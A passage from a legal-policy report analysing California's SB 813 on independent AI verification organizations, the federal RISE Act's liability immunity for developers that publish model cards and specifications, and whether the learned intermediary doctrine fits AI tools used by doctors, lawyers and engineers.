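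This was a large concession, although only a few words changed. The presumption protected only developers, so the pedestrian's family could have sued the fleet company as if the certificate did not exist. A negligence claim against the developer would have been hardly any harder than before, since the wording suggests the weaker kind of presumption. The text was also narrower than the presumption "against liability" that the committee described in its analysis of AB 316, and might not have helped the developer at all against a claim that the software was defective.

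The amendments also required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for MROs, including disclosure of their donors and certification revenue. The state could charge MROs fees to cover its costs.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the presumption might encourage lawsuits that people would not otherwise have brought, which could burden the courts. It is hard to see why a presumption that helped defendants would do this. The committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, which stopped it for the rest of the year.

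McNerney removed the presumption on January 5, 2026. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), dated January 23, lists no liability provision among the bill's terms. Its cost section still mentions a presumption only because it repeats the 2025 estimate. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 on January 27. So neither the defense nor the presumption reached a vote of the full Senate or Assembly.

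The January version renamed the certifiers "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, and let a new state commission designate them. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, and had to wait a year after leaving before working for an IVO. The bill kept certification but no longer gave it a stated effect in court. TechNet, still opposed, now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". This is some evidence that the liability protection had been the main reason for developers to take part.

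### Rebuilding the bill in the Assembly

On June 16, 2026, McNerney rewrote the bill again. The commission would now publish two levels of standards for AI audits. Ordinary AI auditors could apply the minimum standard, which would test whether a system complied with California law. IVOs would specialize in the advanced standard, which would test whether a system went substantially further.

By the summer of 2026, SB 813 would take effect only if Assembly Bill 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also became law. In 2025, AB 1405 had proposed that auditors enroll with the state before performing audits required by law. Its purpose was now to create a registry of AI auditors.

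The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), prepared for a July 1 hearing, explains why the state might want to organize auditors before requiring audits. Legislators had written independent audits into several AI bills, including SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, and then removed them. No California law yet required an independent audit of an AI system. In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups had called the existing AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could conduct audits, what standards they would use and how they would stay independent.

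Supporters made the same argument. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said no reliable standards existed for who was qualified to test advanced AI, and liked having a permanent body that could revise the standards. The Chamber replied that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet feared that each state would develop its own idea of best practice. None of the consumer groups that had fought the 2025 defense appeared on the committee's list of opponents.

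At the July hearing McNerney also agreed to add a sentence about lawsuits. The fact that an AI system had been audited under a standard published by the commission would be relevant, but not conclusive, in a suit over harm from the system. The committee presented this as one of several changes in response to "stakeholder feedback" and did not explain it further.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and the state's Department of Technology warned that the commission's work would overlap with SB 53. Amendments on August 13 ended the bill's dependence on AB 1405. On August 24, McNerney removed the commission and the two levels of standards from the bill and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency.

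A less conspicuous change on August 26 matters more for independence. The August 24 text barred an IVO from having "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The August 26 text dropped the word "financial" and expressly allowed an IVO to accept payment from that company.

The Assembly passed the bill on August 30 by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes the same day. The official history records the Senate vote as 37–0, but the roll call on LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) has 39 votes in favor. Senator Jerry McNerney argued that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office's *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

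### What the law does

SB 813 became Chapter 179 of California's 2026 statutes. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) includes the final text, but the summary above it is outdated and still describes the commission.

The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements for IVOs, the criteria for choosing them and the procedures for suspending them. The first designation could come after that date. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they intend to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. Grounds for suspension include misleading reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

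No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to release a model in California. The agency must publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its standards and methods, and on changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions. The 2025 bill would also have required an MRO to report aggregate results and whether developers had made the repairs it ordered. The final law has no such requirement, so the public may learn how an IVO tests models without learning the results.

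An IVO can charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but the client can still hire a different IVO next time, and an IVO that specializes in frontier models will have few potential clients. In a framework published in June 2026, Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the framework, but the California law provides neither kind of funding. The conflict of interest is less serious than it was in 2025, though, because a favorable assessment no longer defeats an injured person's claim.

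CIO Dive reported that on the same day Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates the registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Anthropic, which supported SB 813, distinguished auditors, who check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, from IVOs, which have the expertise to test the model itself for dangerous capabilities.

### "Relevant to, but not conclusive of"

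The sentence about lawsuits remained as section 8898.4(b), which was also the number of the original defense. Whenever a plaintiff alleges that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI caused harm, the fact that someone performed an audit under "a standard identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

The clause adds little in a negligence case. Under California's Evidence Code, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to prove or disprove a disputed fact that matters to the case, and relevant evidence is generally admissible. A serious outside audit bears on whether the developer took reasonable care, so a judge would probably have admitted it without the clause. The clause comes close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California described in April 2025 as existing law.

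Section 8898.4(b) may matter more when the plaintiff claims that the product was defective, because the developer's care is not supposed to be at issue in such a case. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry practice in a design defect case for some purposes, but not to show that the manufacturer had acted reasonably. A developer could cite the clause to get an audit before the jury in a case like this, since the clause covers the whole lawsuit, not only negligence claims. The plaintiff would reply that the audit must still help answer a question the jury has to decide.

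The clause covers only the fact that an audit took place. If a developer wants to use the auditor's written conclusions to prove that its model was safe, the report is hearsay, and the developer needs an exception to the hearsay rule or a witness who can testify. The judge can probably still exclude evidence of an audit that would mislead the jury more than inform it. If the jury hears about the audit, the plaintiff can ask who paid for it, what the auditor tested and whether the developer later changed the model.

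Plaintiffs can use the clause too. If an audit found a danger and the developer ignored it, the audit is strong evidence of carelessness. The law does not establish liability "solely for failure to comply" with a standard, but "solely" leaves plaintiffs room to argue that skipping a recognized audit is one sign of carelessness among others. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the final bill partly because it could turn voluntary audits into something courts expect. If courts come to expect them, a bill that began by protecting certified developers will have increased the legal risk for developers that avoid assessment.

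The clause leaves the terms "identified" and "audit" unclear. The July version referred to standards the commission had published, but the final law only requires the agency to "identify and consider" existing standards while it writes its criteria for IVOs. It is unclear whether every standard the agency considers counts as "identified", and the Business Software Alliance also objected to this. The law defines a "covered AI audit" as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which would not obviously include an IVO's test of whether a model helps people build weapons. Because section 8898.4(b) says only "audit", a court could read it more broadly. If it doesn't, the clause won't cover the technical testing that IVOs specialize in, and a developer that wants the jury to hear about that testing will have to rely on the ordinary rules of evidence.

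## The federal RISE Act: immunity for published model documents

US Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced S. 2081, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act (RISE Act), on June 12, 2025, while California legislators were debating private certifiers. The bill would apply when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The developer would be immune from civil liability if it had told professionals about the product's known faults and had published a model card and a model specification, neither of which would need approval.

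### Whose work and which errors

The immunity depends on whether the person using the product was a "learned professional." U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) defines this as someone with specialized training and a license or other government authorization, who owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment when using tools such as AI. Physicians, attorneys and licensed engineers would qualify, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash at home would not, so suits over consumer chatbots could continue.

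Developers could lose immunity because of the reference to independent judgment. It may describe how the person generally works or how they acted in the incident at issue. On the second reading, a doctor who copied a dose from the screen without thinking was not acting as a learned professional, so the developer has no immunity. A court would probably reject that reading, because Lummis wants professionals to answer for failing to check.

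A "client" is someone who engages the professional, relies on the professional's advice, and has a relationship with the professional governed by professional rules. But the immunity isn't limited to claims by clients. If an engineer uses AI software to design a footbridge for a city and the bridge collapses, the engineer was serving a client, so the immunity would apparently also block suits by injured pedestrians, who, unlike the city, didn't choose the engineer.

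The bill defines "error" in two ways. It can be false, misleading or incomplete output, including an action or a material omission, if a reasonable developer could have foreseen the harm. It can also be a failure to do something the product expressly or implicitly claims to do. Foreseeability normally helps the plaintiff, but under the first definition the developer may have to argue that the harm was foreseeable to claim immunity, and that argument also helps a plaintiff who accuses it of recklessness. Some injuries involve no error, so the immunity probably doesn't cover a patient's claim that a medical tool leaked their records.

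"Developer" covers anyone who trains or modifies an AI product, controls its design or intended uses, or sells it under its own brand. If a startup builds a diagnostic assistant on another company's model, both companies are developers. A hospital that retrains the assistant on its own records might be one too. The startup cannot publish training instructions it has never seen, and the bill doesn't make clear whether the startup would lose its immunity if the model's maker kept them secret. VentureBeat (2025) advised engineers to confirm that every upstream vendor had published its documents.

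### What the developer has to publish

The model card is a public technical document that describes the product's training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses and limitations, along with what the developer does to find and reduce errors.

The model specification would reveal more. It consists of the developer's instructions that set the product's intended behavior and materially influence its output across users. These include the system prompt, which a model receives before the user's first message, and any other text or images the user cannot see. The specification also includes any "constitution" or similar document that guided the model's training, and the instructions and scoring rubrics for people whose ratings help train it. The clause on hidden text, read literally, would cover a patient's chart that hospital software passes to the model in the background,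 but a court would presumably limit the clause to material the developer supplied.

The developer must publish the card and the specification before deployment and maintain them afterward. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the fields in which they should use it. The bill sets no deadline for this documentation and doesn't require the developer to make it public.

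Some leading developers already publish part of what the bill would require. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are long documents about how each company wants its models to behave. Anthropic also publishes the main system prompts for its Claude apps. But companies generally keep their rating instructions and scoring rubrics private, along with much of the hidden text that connects a model to tools such as web search. To qualify for immunity, they would have to publish that material or justify redacting it.

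The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball (2025), has a less intrusive requirement. It defines a model specification as a readable public document that sets out the system's goals, its unbreakable rules and how it ranks conflicting instructions. The document must describe how the developer uses these principles in training, but need not reproduce the instructions to raters. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish something close to this.

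Even a complete specification describes only what the developer wants the model to do. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis would learn more from the performance figures in the model card.

### Redactions

A developer may redact the model specification but not the model card. Each redaction must protect a trade secret unrelated to the product's safety, and the developer must justify it in writing at the same time.

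This rule may be too strict. A developer would lose the immunity if it redacted an instruction that helps a model recognize questions about nerve agents, because the instruction concerns safety, even if publishing it would help people evade the safeguard. VentureBeat warned that publishing prompts and failure modes would help attackers. Ball would also allow redactions for cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

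The rule would be hard to enforce. Ball's draft would make the developer keep an unredacted copy for five years, but the RISE Act has no such requirement and does not specify who should receive the justification. A plaintiff who suspected that a blacked-out paragraph was about safety would have to ask a judge to order the developer to produce the original.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the bill, worried that companies would redact too much, citing intellectual property. According to VentureBeat, he wanted them to explain how each redaction served the public interest.

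### Recklessness and the 30-day update

The immunity covers carelessness but not recklessness or willful misconduct. The bill defines neither term. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that the defendant knew about or that was obvious, so a plaintiff would need evidence of what the developer knew. The bill also doesn't specify which side has to prove that the developer was or was not reckless.

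After deployment, the developer has 30 days to update its documents whenever it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material way in which the product fails. A developer that misses the deadline loses immunity only if its failure to update proximately causes a harm after the deadline, meaning that the failure was a sufficiently direct cause. This is more lenient than VentureBeat's report that a developer that missed the deadline would lose its protection.

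Suppose a developer discovers on March 1 that its prescribing tool sometimes confuses pounds with kilograms. It has until March 31 to update its documents. If the mistake injures a patient on March 20, the missing warning does not affect the immunity. If the mistake injures another patient on April 10 and the developer still has not updated the documents, that patient can argue that the delay caused the injury. The developer can reply that the doctor had never opened the model card and would not have read a new version either.

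The patient may have a better argument that the developer was reckless. A developer that knew about the confusion and kept selling the tool unchanged might lose its immunity even within the 30 days. But the update rule itself doesn't require the developer to fix the tool, withdraw it or send doctors an urgent message.

The causation test applies only to updates. A developer that never published a proper model card gets no immunity, whether or not a better card would have prevented the injury. Immunity could therefore depend on whether a release is a new product, which needs documents before deployment, or a new version of an old one, which can run for 30 days without them. The bill defines neither term.

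### The claims that would disappear

"Civil liability" in the bill covers negligence and product liability, and is not limited to suits by injured people. A clinic that bought a diagnostic tool might be unable to sue for breach of warranty if the tool did not work as advertised, because that failure is one of the bill's two kinds of error. A doctor who paid a malpractice judgment might be unable to recover part of it from the developer. The immunity could also block some suits by state attorneys general.

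The bill overrides state law wherever a developer qualifies for the immunity, except for state claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or conduct outside a professional's use of the product. The clinic could still sue if a developer lied about its tool's accuracy, but the immunity might apply if the developer overstated the accuracy through carelessness.

When Lummis introduced the RISE Act, the House had already passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The RISE Act was much narrower, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025). It would override state rules on liability, not on the design of AI systems, and would do so only for professional use and only for developers that met its conditions. It would not affect suits over self-driving cars.

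### No pass mark and no examiner

A developer could qualify for immunity even if its product performs badly. If the developer accurately reported in a model card that its radiology tool missed one tumor in five, the disclosure would count toward the immunity. The bill sets no minimum score and names no dangerous capability to test for, such as helping someone make a weapon. It also doesn't require an outside organization to check the developer's results.

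The model card must be "consistent with industry standards" and at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". The bill identifies neither the standards nor the peers. A court could compare a small radiology company with other radiology companies or with OpenAI, and could measure its card against the best in the industry or a typical one. A court seems more likely to use a typical card, which would let companies keep the standard low by all disclosing little. But if a few large developers began to publish more, the others would have to follow or risk losing their immunity.

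Because no agency reviews the documents, nobody would settle these questions before an injury. A judge, and perhaps a jury, would be the first to rule on a model card, possibly years after the developer wrote it. Each side would probably hire experts to compare the card with others from the same period. The developer might have to go through much of an expensive lawsuit before learning whether it was immune.

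This is a serious weakness in a bill meant to provide certainty. A company with a SAFETY Act certificate knows before any attack that DHS has approved its product, but under the RISE Act, two courts could reach opposite conclusions about the same model card. The RISE Act also doesn't require developers to keep old versions of their documents. Ball's draft would require a public archive of every version of the specification, with a log of the changes. A similar archive of model cards would at least let a court see what professionals could have read at the time.

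The bill also has a mixed effect on testing. A developer that found a fault could disclose it and keep its immunity, so disclosure would be safer than under ordinary negligence law. But the duty to disclose covers only "known" limitations, and the 30-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers one, so a developer that tests less has less to disclose. The main incentive to test more is the requirement that a developer's model card be as rigorous as its peers', and that incentive is weak if those peers test little.

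### The arguments over the bill

Senator Cynthia Lummis argues that responsibility should lie with the person who exercises professional judgment. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), she says that professionals who use AI must still verify its output and stand behind their advice. Developers would supply the information that professionals need to choose and use their tools. The reasoning resembles the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug maker can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors.

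The press release also argues that differing state liability rules discourage investment in AI for professionals. That may be true, but neither the release nor the bill's findings name a product that fear of lawsuits has kept off the market. A uniform federal rule would reduce the differences between states, but it wouldn't have to grant immunity. Congress could instead set one national standard of care.

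Hamid Ekbia of Syracuse University has criticized the bill for putting the burden on professionals. Supporters can answer that professionals already carry it. The bill would not change the standard of care for a doctor or lawyer, and someone who finds a model card inadequate can refuse to use the product. That answer is only partial, because professionals who relied on defective software would lose the chance to share the damages with its developer. A long technical document may also do little to help a doctor on a busy shift spot a plausible but wrong recommendation. If the doctor was not careless, the patient would bear the loss.

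Kokotajlo instead objected that developers could opt out. A company that earned little from professional users could keep its specification secret and accept ordinary liability, and the company with the most alarming instructions might have the strongest reason to do so. He also thought that 30 days could be too long to wait for disclosure in a crisis. VentureBeat reported that the AI Futures Project nevertheless "tentatively" endorsed the bill.

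Its support makes sense if the main goal is public disclosure. The immunity covers only professional use, but many doctors and lawyers use the same general-purpose models as everyone else. To get the immunity, a developer might therefore have to publish instructions that shape the model's behavior for all its users. The bill's findings also mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) and superintelligence, which suggests that the bill is about more than malpractice. The public could learn a good deal about a powerful model in exchange for a fairly narrow immunity, although the burden would fall on the people injured within that narrow area, who could not recover damages from the developer.

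Ball's draft would make publication compulsory, without the opt-out or the immunity. It covers language models designed mainly for children, and developers with at least 25 million monthly users whose products minors might foreseeably use. The Federal Trade Commission could seek civil penalties from developers that failed to publish. In return, developers would get a three-year pause on new state obligations in several areas of AI regulation, but injured people could still bring ordinary tort claims.

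### The bill's status and possible successors

The RISE Act has not advanced since the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Lummis introduced it. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors and no later action. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* also lists it as in committee, with no hearings or amendments. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" in May 2026, with no matching House bill.

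The bill will expire when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely. Lummis is retiring, and Harriet Hageman won her seat on November 3, according to the Associated Press's *Republican Harriet Hageman wins election to U.S. Senate from Wyoming* (2026). Another member would have to reintroduce the proposal with a new effective date, since the original date of December 1, 2025 has passed. No direct successor to the bill appears to have emerged.

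Recent federal proposals mostly move away from immunity. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts had drafted a "CLAIM Act" to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A group of senators had been negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but those talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

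A 2026 House draft would weaken the rationale for the RISE Act, though it does not mention immunity for professional tools. According to the legal think tank LawAI, the draft would require frontier developers to publish model cards and safety frameworks, and would authorize a federal system of regular outside audits. If model cards became compulsory, a revived RISE Act would give frontier developers immunity partly for documents they already had to publish. The public would gain mainly the model specification, the document developers have the most reason to keep private.

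## The learned intermediary doctrine as a basis for shielding developers

Lummis's argument for the RISE Act, that professionals should be responsible for the tools they use, has a precedent in drug law. A company that sells a dangerous product must ordinarily warn the people who use it, but a prescription drug manufacturer can usually meet that duty by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. The doctor, as the "learned intermediary" between manufacturer and patient, decides what to tell the patient. If the doctor read about a side effect and never mentioned it, the injured patient can sue the doctor for failing to pass on the warning, but can't sue the manufacturer.

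### From *Sterling Drug* to the Restatement

The doctrine's name comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1966), a case the manufacturer lost. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a drug widely prescribed for arthritis, daily for about four years, and it permanently damaged her retinas. Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that only a few unusually sensitive people would suffer. Sellers of over-the-counter products had won with that argument, partly because most buyers don't know their own sensitivities and would learn little from a label. The federal appeals court thought prescription drugs were different, because a doctor who knew the early symptoms could watch for them and probably prevent the injury.

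Sterling also blamed Cornish's doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. The court considered this irrelevant, because if Sterling had not made reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, it was liable whatever they had done. The company had added the risk to its "product card" for doctors in 1960, but did not write to every doctor until January 1963. The jury could find from the testimony that doctors did not regularly consult the cards, and the court upheld the verdict. An AI developer that updates a model card without notifying anyone could also be found not to have made reasonable efforts to warn.

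The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence judges, included the doctrine in section 6(d) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under the rule, which Justice O'Hern (1999) quotes in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories*, the manufacturer must give reasonable warnings to doctors and other health care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. It must warn the patient instead if it knows, or has reason to know, that the providers will not be in that position. The standard example is a mass vaccination clinic, where patients may get the vaccine without a doctor weighing their individual risks.

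Courts usually justify the doctrine by reasoning that the doctor knows the patient and is trained to weigh a drug's risks against its benefits. They also reason that the manufacturer has no good way to reach the patient, especially when pharmacists dispense pills from bulk containers and the patient never sees the original packaging.

### Limits

The doctrine defeats only failure-to-warn claims, and only if the warning to the doctor was adequate. A patient can still sue the manufacturer over a contaminated batch. A legislature that copied the doctrine would protect AI developers much less than the RISE Act would, because the Act would also block claims for carelessness and defective design.

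Even a failure-to-warn claim has become easier to prove in California. According to *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026), the state's supreme court held in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024) that a patient need not show that a stronger warning would have changed the doctor's decision. The patient can instead show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment.

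In *Perez*, the New Jersey Supreme Court made an exception for advertising. Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive implant, on television and in women's magazines. Women who used it alleged that the advertisements praised its convenience and left out the side effects, including pain and scarring from its removal. The court held, five to two, that a company that markets a drug directly to consumers must also warn them. O'Hern reasoned that a company able to persuade patients to ask for a drug by name can hardly claim it has no way to reach them. If the company's warnings complied with federal drug rules, it gets a rebuttable presumption that they were adequate. An AI developer that sells a diagnostic tool to clinics while advertising its accuracy to patients could face the same argument.

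West Virginia's highest court rejected the doctrine entirely in 2007, in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl*. Nancy Gellner had died on the third day after starting Propulsid, a drug that her doctor had prescribed and partly supplied from the manufacturer's free samples. Chief Justice Davis called the usual justifications for the doctrine "largely outdated and unpersuasive". A federal court had counted 48 states that accepted it, but Davis found only 21 whose highest courts had expressly adopted it, plus North Carolina, which had done so by statute. In a concurring opinion, Justice Maynard objected that the doctrine would keep a small-town doctor in the lawsuit while releasing the company that had heavily advertised the drug. A dissent defended the doctrine as sound so long as courts kept the Restatement's exceptions.

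The West Virginia Legislature later sided with the dissent. Under its statute on *Adequate pharmaceutical warnings*, a patient who claims that a warning was inadequate must prove that the manufacturer acted unreasonably in failing to warn health care providers. The defense-side blogger Bexis dates the change to May 2016.

The third case, from Washington State, is the closest to AI because it concerned a complex machine that a hospital had bought for its doctors. In 2008, a surgeon removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a surgical robot. It was the surgeon's first unsupervised operation with the robot, after two supervised ones. The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, had advised surgeons to avoid patients who were obese or had had lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor was severely obese and had had three such surgeries, and the surgeon did not use the steep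 tilt. Taylor suffered a torn rectum and lasting injuries, and died about four years later.

In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.*, a jury found that the maker of a surgical robot had adequately warned the surgeon. Justice Owens (2017) threw out the verdict because the jury should have considered whether the company had also warned the hospital. The hospital owned the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, and the surgeon had no duty to pass warnings to the hospital. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs a copy of the airplane's manual as much as its pilots do. The court also held that manufacturers are strictly liable for inadequate warnings about such devices, so they cannot excuse a poor warning by showing that they took reasonable care.

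The majority never explained how a warning to the hospital would have helped Taylor, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2017) complained, but a hospital that knew the weight guideline could have refused to let a beginner operate on a patient so far outside it. Hospitals, law firms and engineering companies similarly choose AI tools, configure them and decide which employees may rely on them. Under the reasoning in *Taylor*, a developer would have to warn these organizations as well as the individual professional.

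### Doctors, lawyers and engineers

Doctors, lawyers and engineers usually know things about a case that the developer does not. A lawyer has interviewed the client, for example, and an engineer has visited the site. This is a reason to leave the final decision to the professional, but it is a weaker one when the software has processed a patient's entire record and the doctor has had ten minutes with the patient.

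The second justification, that the professional can weigh the risk, depends on what the warning says. Cornish's doctors could have acted on a warning about Aralen, because it would have told them which symptoms to look for. A warning that an AI tool is sometimes wrong doesn't tell the user which answers are wrong, so the user has to check each one, and some are much harder to check than others. A lawyer can look up a cited case, and an engineer can often recalculate a load. But a radiologist who gets a cancer risk score from a scan may have nothing to compare it with except their own reading, which the score may already have influenced.

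Xu considers the doctrine a "categorical mismatch" for opaque generative AI, because a clinician is less able than the developer to detect a fluent answer with invented evidence. In Xu's hypothetical case, a language model recommends the full dose of the blood thinner apixaban for an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kilograms and has poor kidney function, and cites a guideline that doesn't exist. The drug's label calls for half the dose if a patient meets two of three criteria, and this patient meets all three. The example is weaker than Xu suggests, since the doctor could have found the mistake by reading the label. Xu argues more convincingly that a doctor in a busy clinic may not check the label after seeing a detailed and confident justification.

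The third justification mostly fails for AI. A developer whose software runs on a patient's phone can put a warning on the screen. If the tool is built into a hospital's record system, the developer may have no contact with patients, but it has more control over the tool than a drug company has over pills it has already sold. Depending on how it supplies the tool, it may be able to correct the model for every hospital in a day. This makes it harder to justify a rule under which telling the doctor about a fault is enough.

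Engineering is a partial exception. Nobody can warn the pedestrians who will cross a bridge, so it makes sense for the developer to warn the engineer, who can change the design. But unlike a patient, who can refuse a drug, the pedestrians have no chance to refuse the risk. That weakens the case for denying them a claim against the developer on the ground that it warned the engineer.

### Whether professionals catch the errors

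The doctrine works only if professionals notice when something is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard contrary evidence, can keep them from noticing.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review published in October 2026, takes its clearest estimate from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers got 81.3% right with a correct suggestion and 24.8% with a wrong one. Very experienced readers held up better, but their accuracy still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made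 up both the suggestions and the AI product, so these figures may not carry over to hospitals. Still, with so many wrong suggestions, one might have expected the experts to become suspicious.

Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to check. The software's explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

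More training seems to make doctors less prone to automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) randomly assigned radiology residents to different versions of written breast-imaging cases and compared two levels of training. The more senior residents' odds of automation bias were less than a tenth of their juniors' (odds ratio 0.09). But only 20 residents took part, and they read descriptions rather than actual scans.

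The best evidence for relying on professionals comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), a randomized trial in which general cardiologists worked on difficult cases with AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. Many were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. The researchers concluded that cardiologists usually caught the hallucinations, and that the doctors and the model together made fewer errors overall. Because the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' reports, it doesn't include any hallucinations they overlooked.

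So a rule that depends on whether the user has a professional license treats an experienced specialist with time to check, who may be a good safeguard, the same as a tired trainee, who may be a poor one. None of these experiments included lawyers or engineers, whose work is often easier to verify, so they may not defer to AI as often as radiologists do.

### The scholarly dispute

Some writers readily apply the doctrine to medical AI. *AI in Radiology* (2024) describes it as a layer of protection for device companies, which meet their duty to warn by informing physicians. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) think it may still protect a developer from failure-to-warn claims when the tool works inside a hospital's records and a doctor reviews its suggestions. They acknowledge the objection that nobody can meaningfully review reasoning they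 cannot see.

Most of the opposition is based on that objection. *Beyond Automation* (2026) accepts the doctrine as an analogy but considers it strained when a clinician cannot verify the system. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, warns that injured patients will be more likely to go without fair compensation if courts rely on physicians' expertise and Food and Drug Administration decisions.

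*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) calls it a "legal fiction" that AI only ever advises, because clinicians are unlikely to catch most of its errors, particularly if their employer has told them that it performs better than they do. If even senior doctors would have missed an error, a patient will struggle to prove that their doctor was careless. The learned intermediary doctrine would then protect the developer from a failure-to-warn claim on the theory that the doctor was responsible, and malpractice law would protect the doctor because the mistake was reasonable.

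A middle position ties liability to how much the professional actually decides. In a 2023 systematic review, *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, Abràmoff and colleagues would hold the creators of autonomous AI liable for harm from its proper use, and clinicians liable when they can independently evaluate an assistive tool's recommendations. Xu adds an intermediate level where the developer shares liability if the model invented evidence for a harmful error and the clinician could not realistically have checked it. Developers at that level could qualify for a safe harbor through disclosure, technical safeguards, audit records and regulatory compliance.

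Xu would also look at how people use a tool in practice. If clinicians accept 99% of a triage chatbot's "low-risk" ratings and review only the cases it rates as risky, their formal authority to overrule it means little. This test is sensible, and more demanding than asking whether the user is licensed and generally exercises independent judgment. But a court would need logs of what the clinicians saw and did, and the developer or hospital would have to start keeping them before anyone was hurt.

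### When no professional stands in between

When an AI system advises a patient directly, the reason for the doctrine disappears. Etkin and Joralemon conclude that the developer's duty then runs to the patient, though courts have not settled whether negligence, strict product liability or some other theory will govern. The situation resembles the mass vaccination clinic and is already common. In a 2026 poll they cite, about one in three American adults said they had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year.

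Utah is testing an intermediate case. Etkin and Joralemon mention a state pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for a set list of non-controlled drugs. They leave aside the separate medical licensing questions it raises.

Utah's highest court has long accepted the learned intermediary doctrine, most recently in 2025 according to Bexis, but the doctrine only partly fits a renewal. The original prescriber could weigh the drug's risks for that patient, but by the time of the renewal, the patient may have developed a kidney problem or started another drug. If no doctor reviews the request, only the AI could detect these changes. If a court treated the software like a drug or device, the Restatement's second part would require a developer that knew this to warn the patient directly.

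The doctrine would be even harder to apply to new prescriptions. Suppose a state let an AI system prescribe acne creams and loosened the supervision in stages. While a doctor approved every prescription, patients would have an intermediary, but the doctor might know them only through what the software collected. A doctor who reviewed prescriptions only afterward might catch a mistake in time to limit the harm, but would not decide whether the patient got the drug. If the doctor later checked only a sample, most patients would have no doctor involved.

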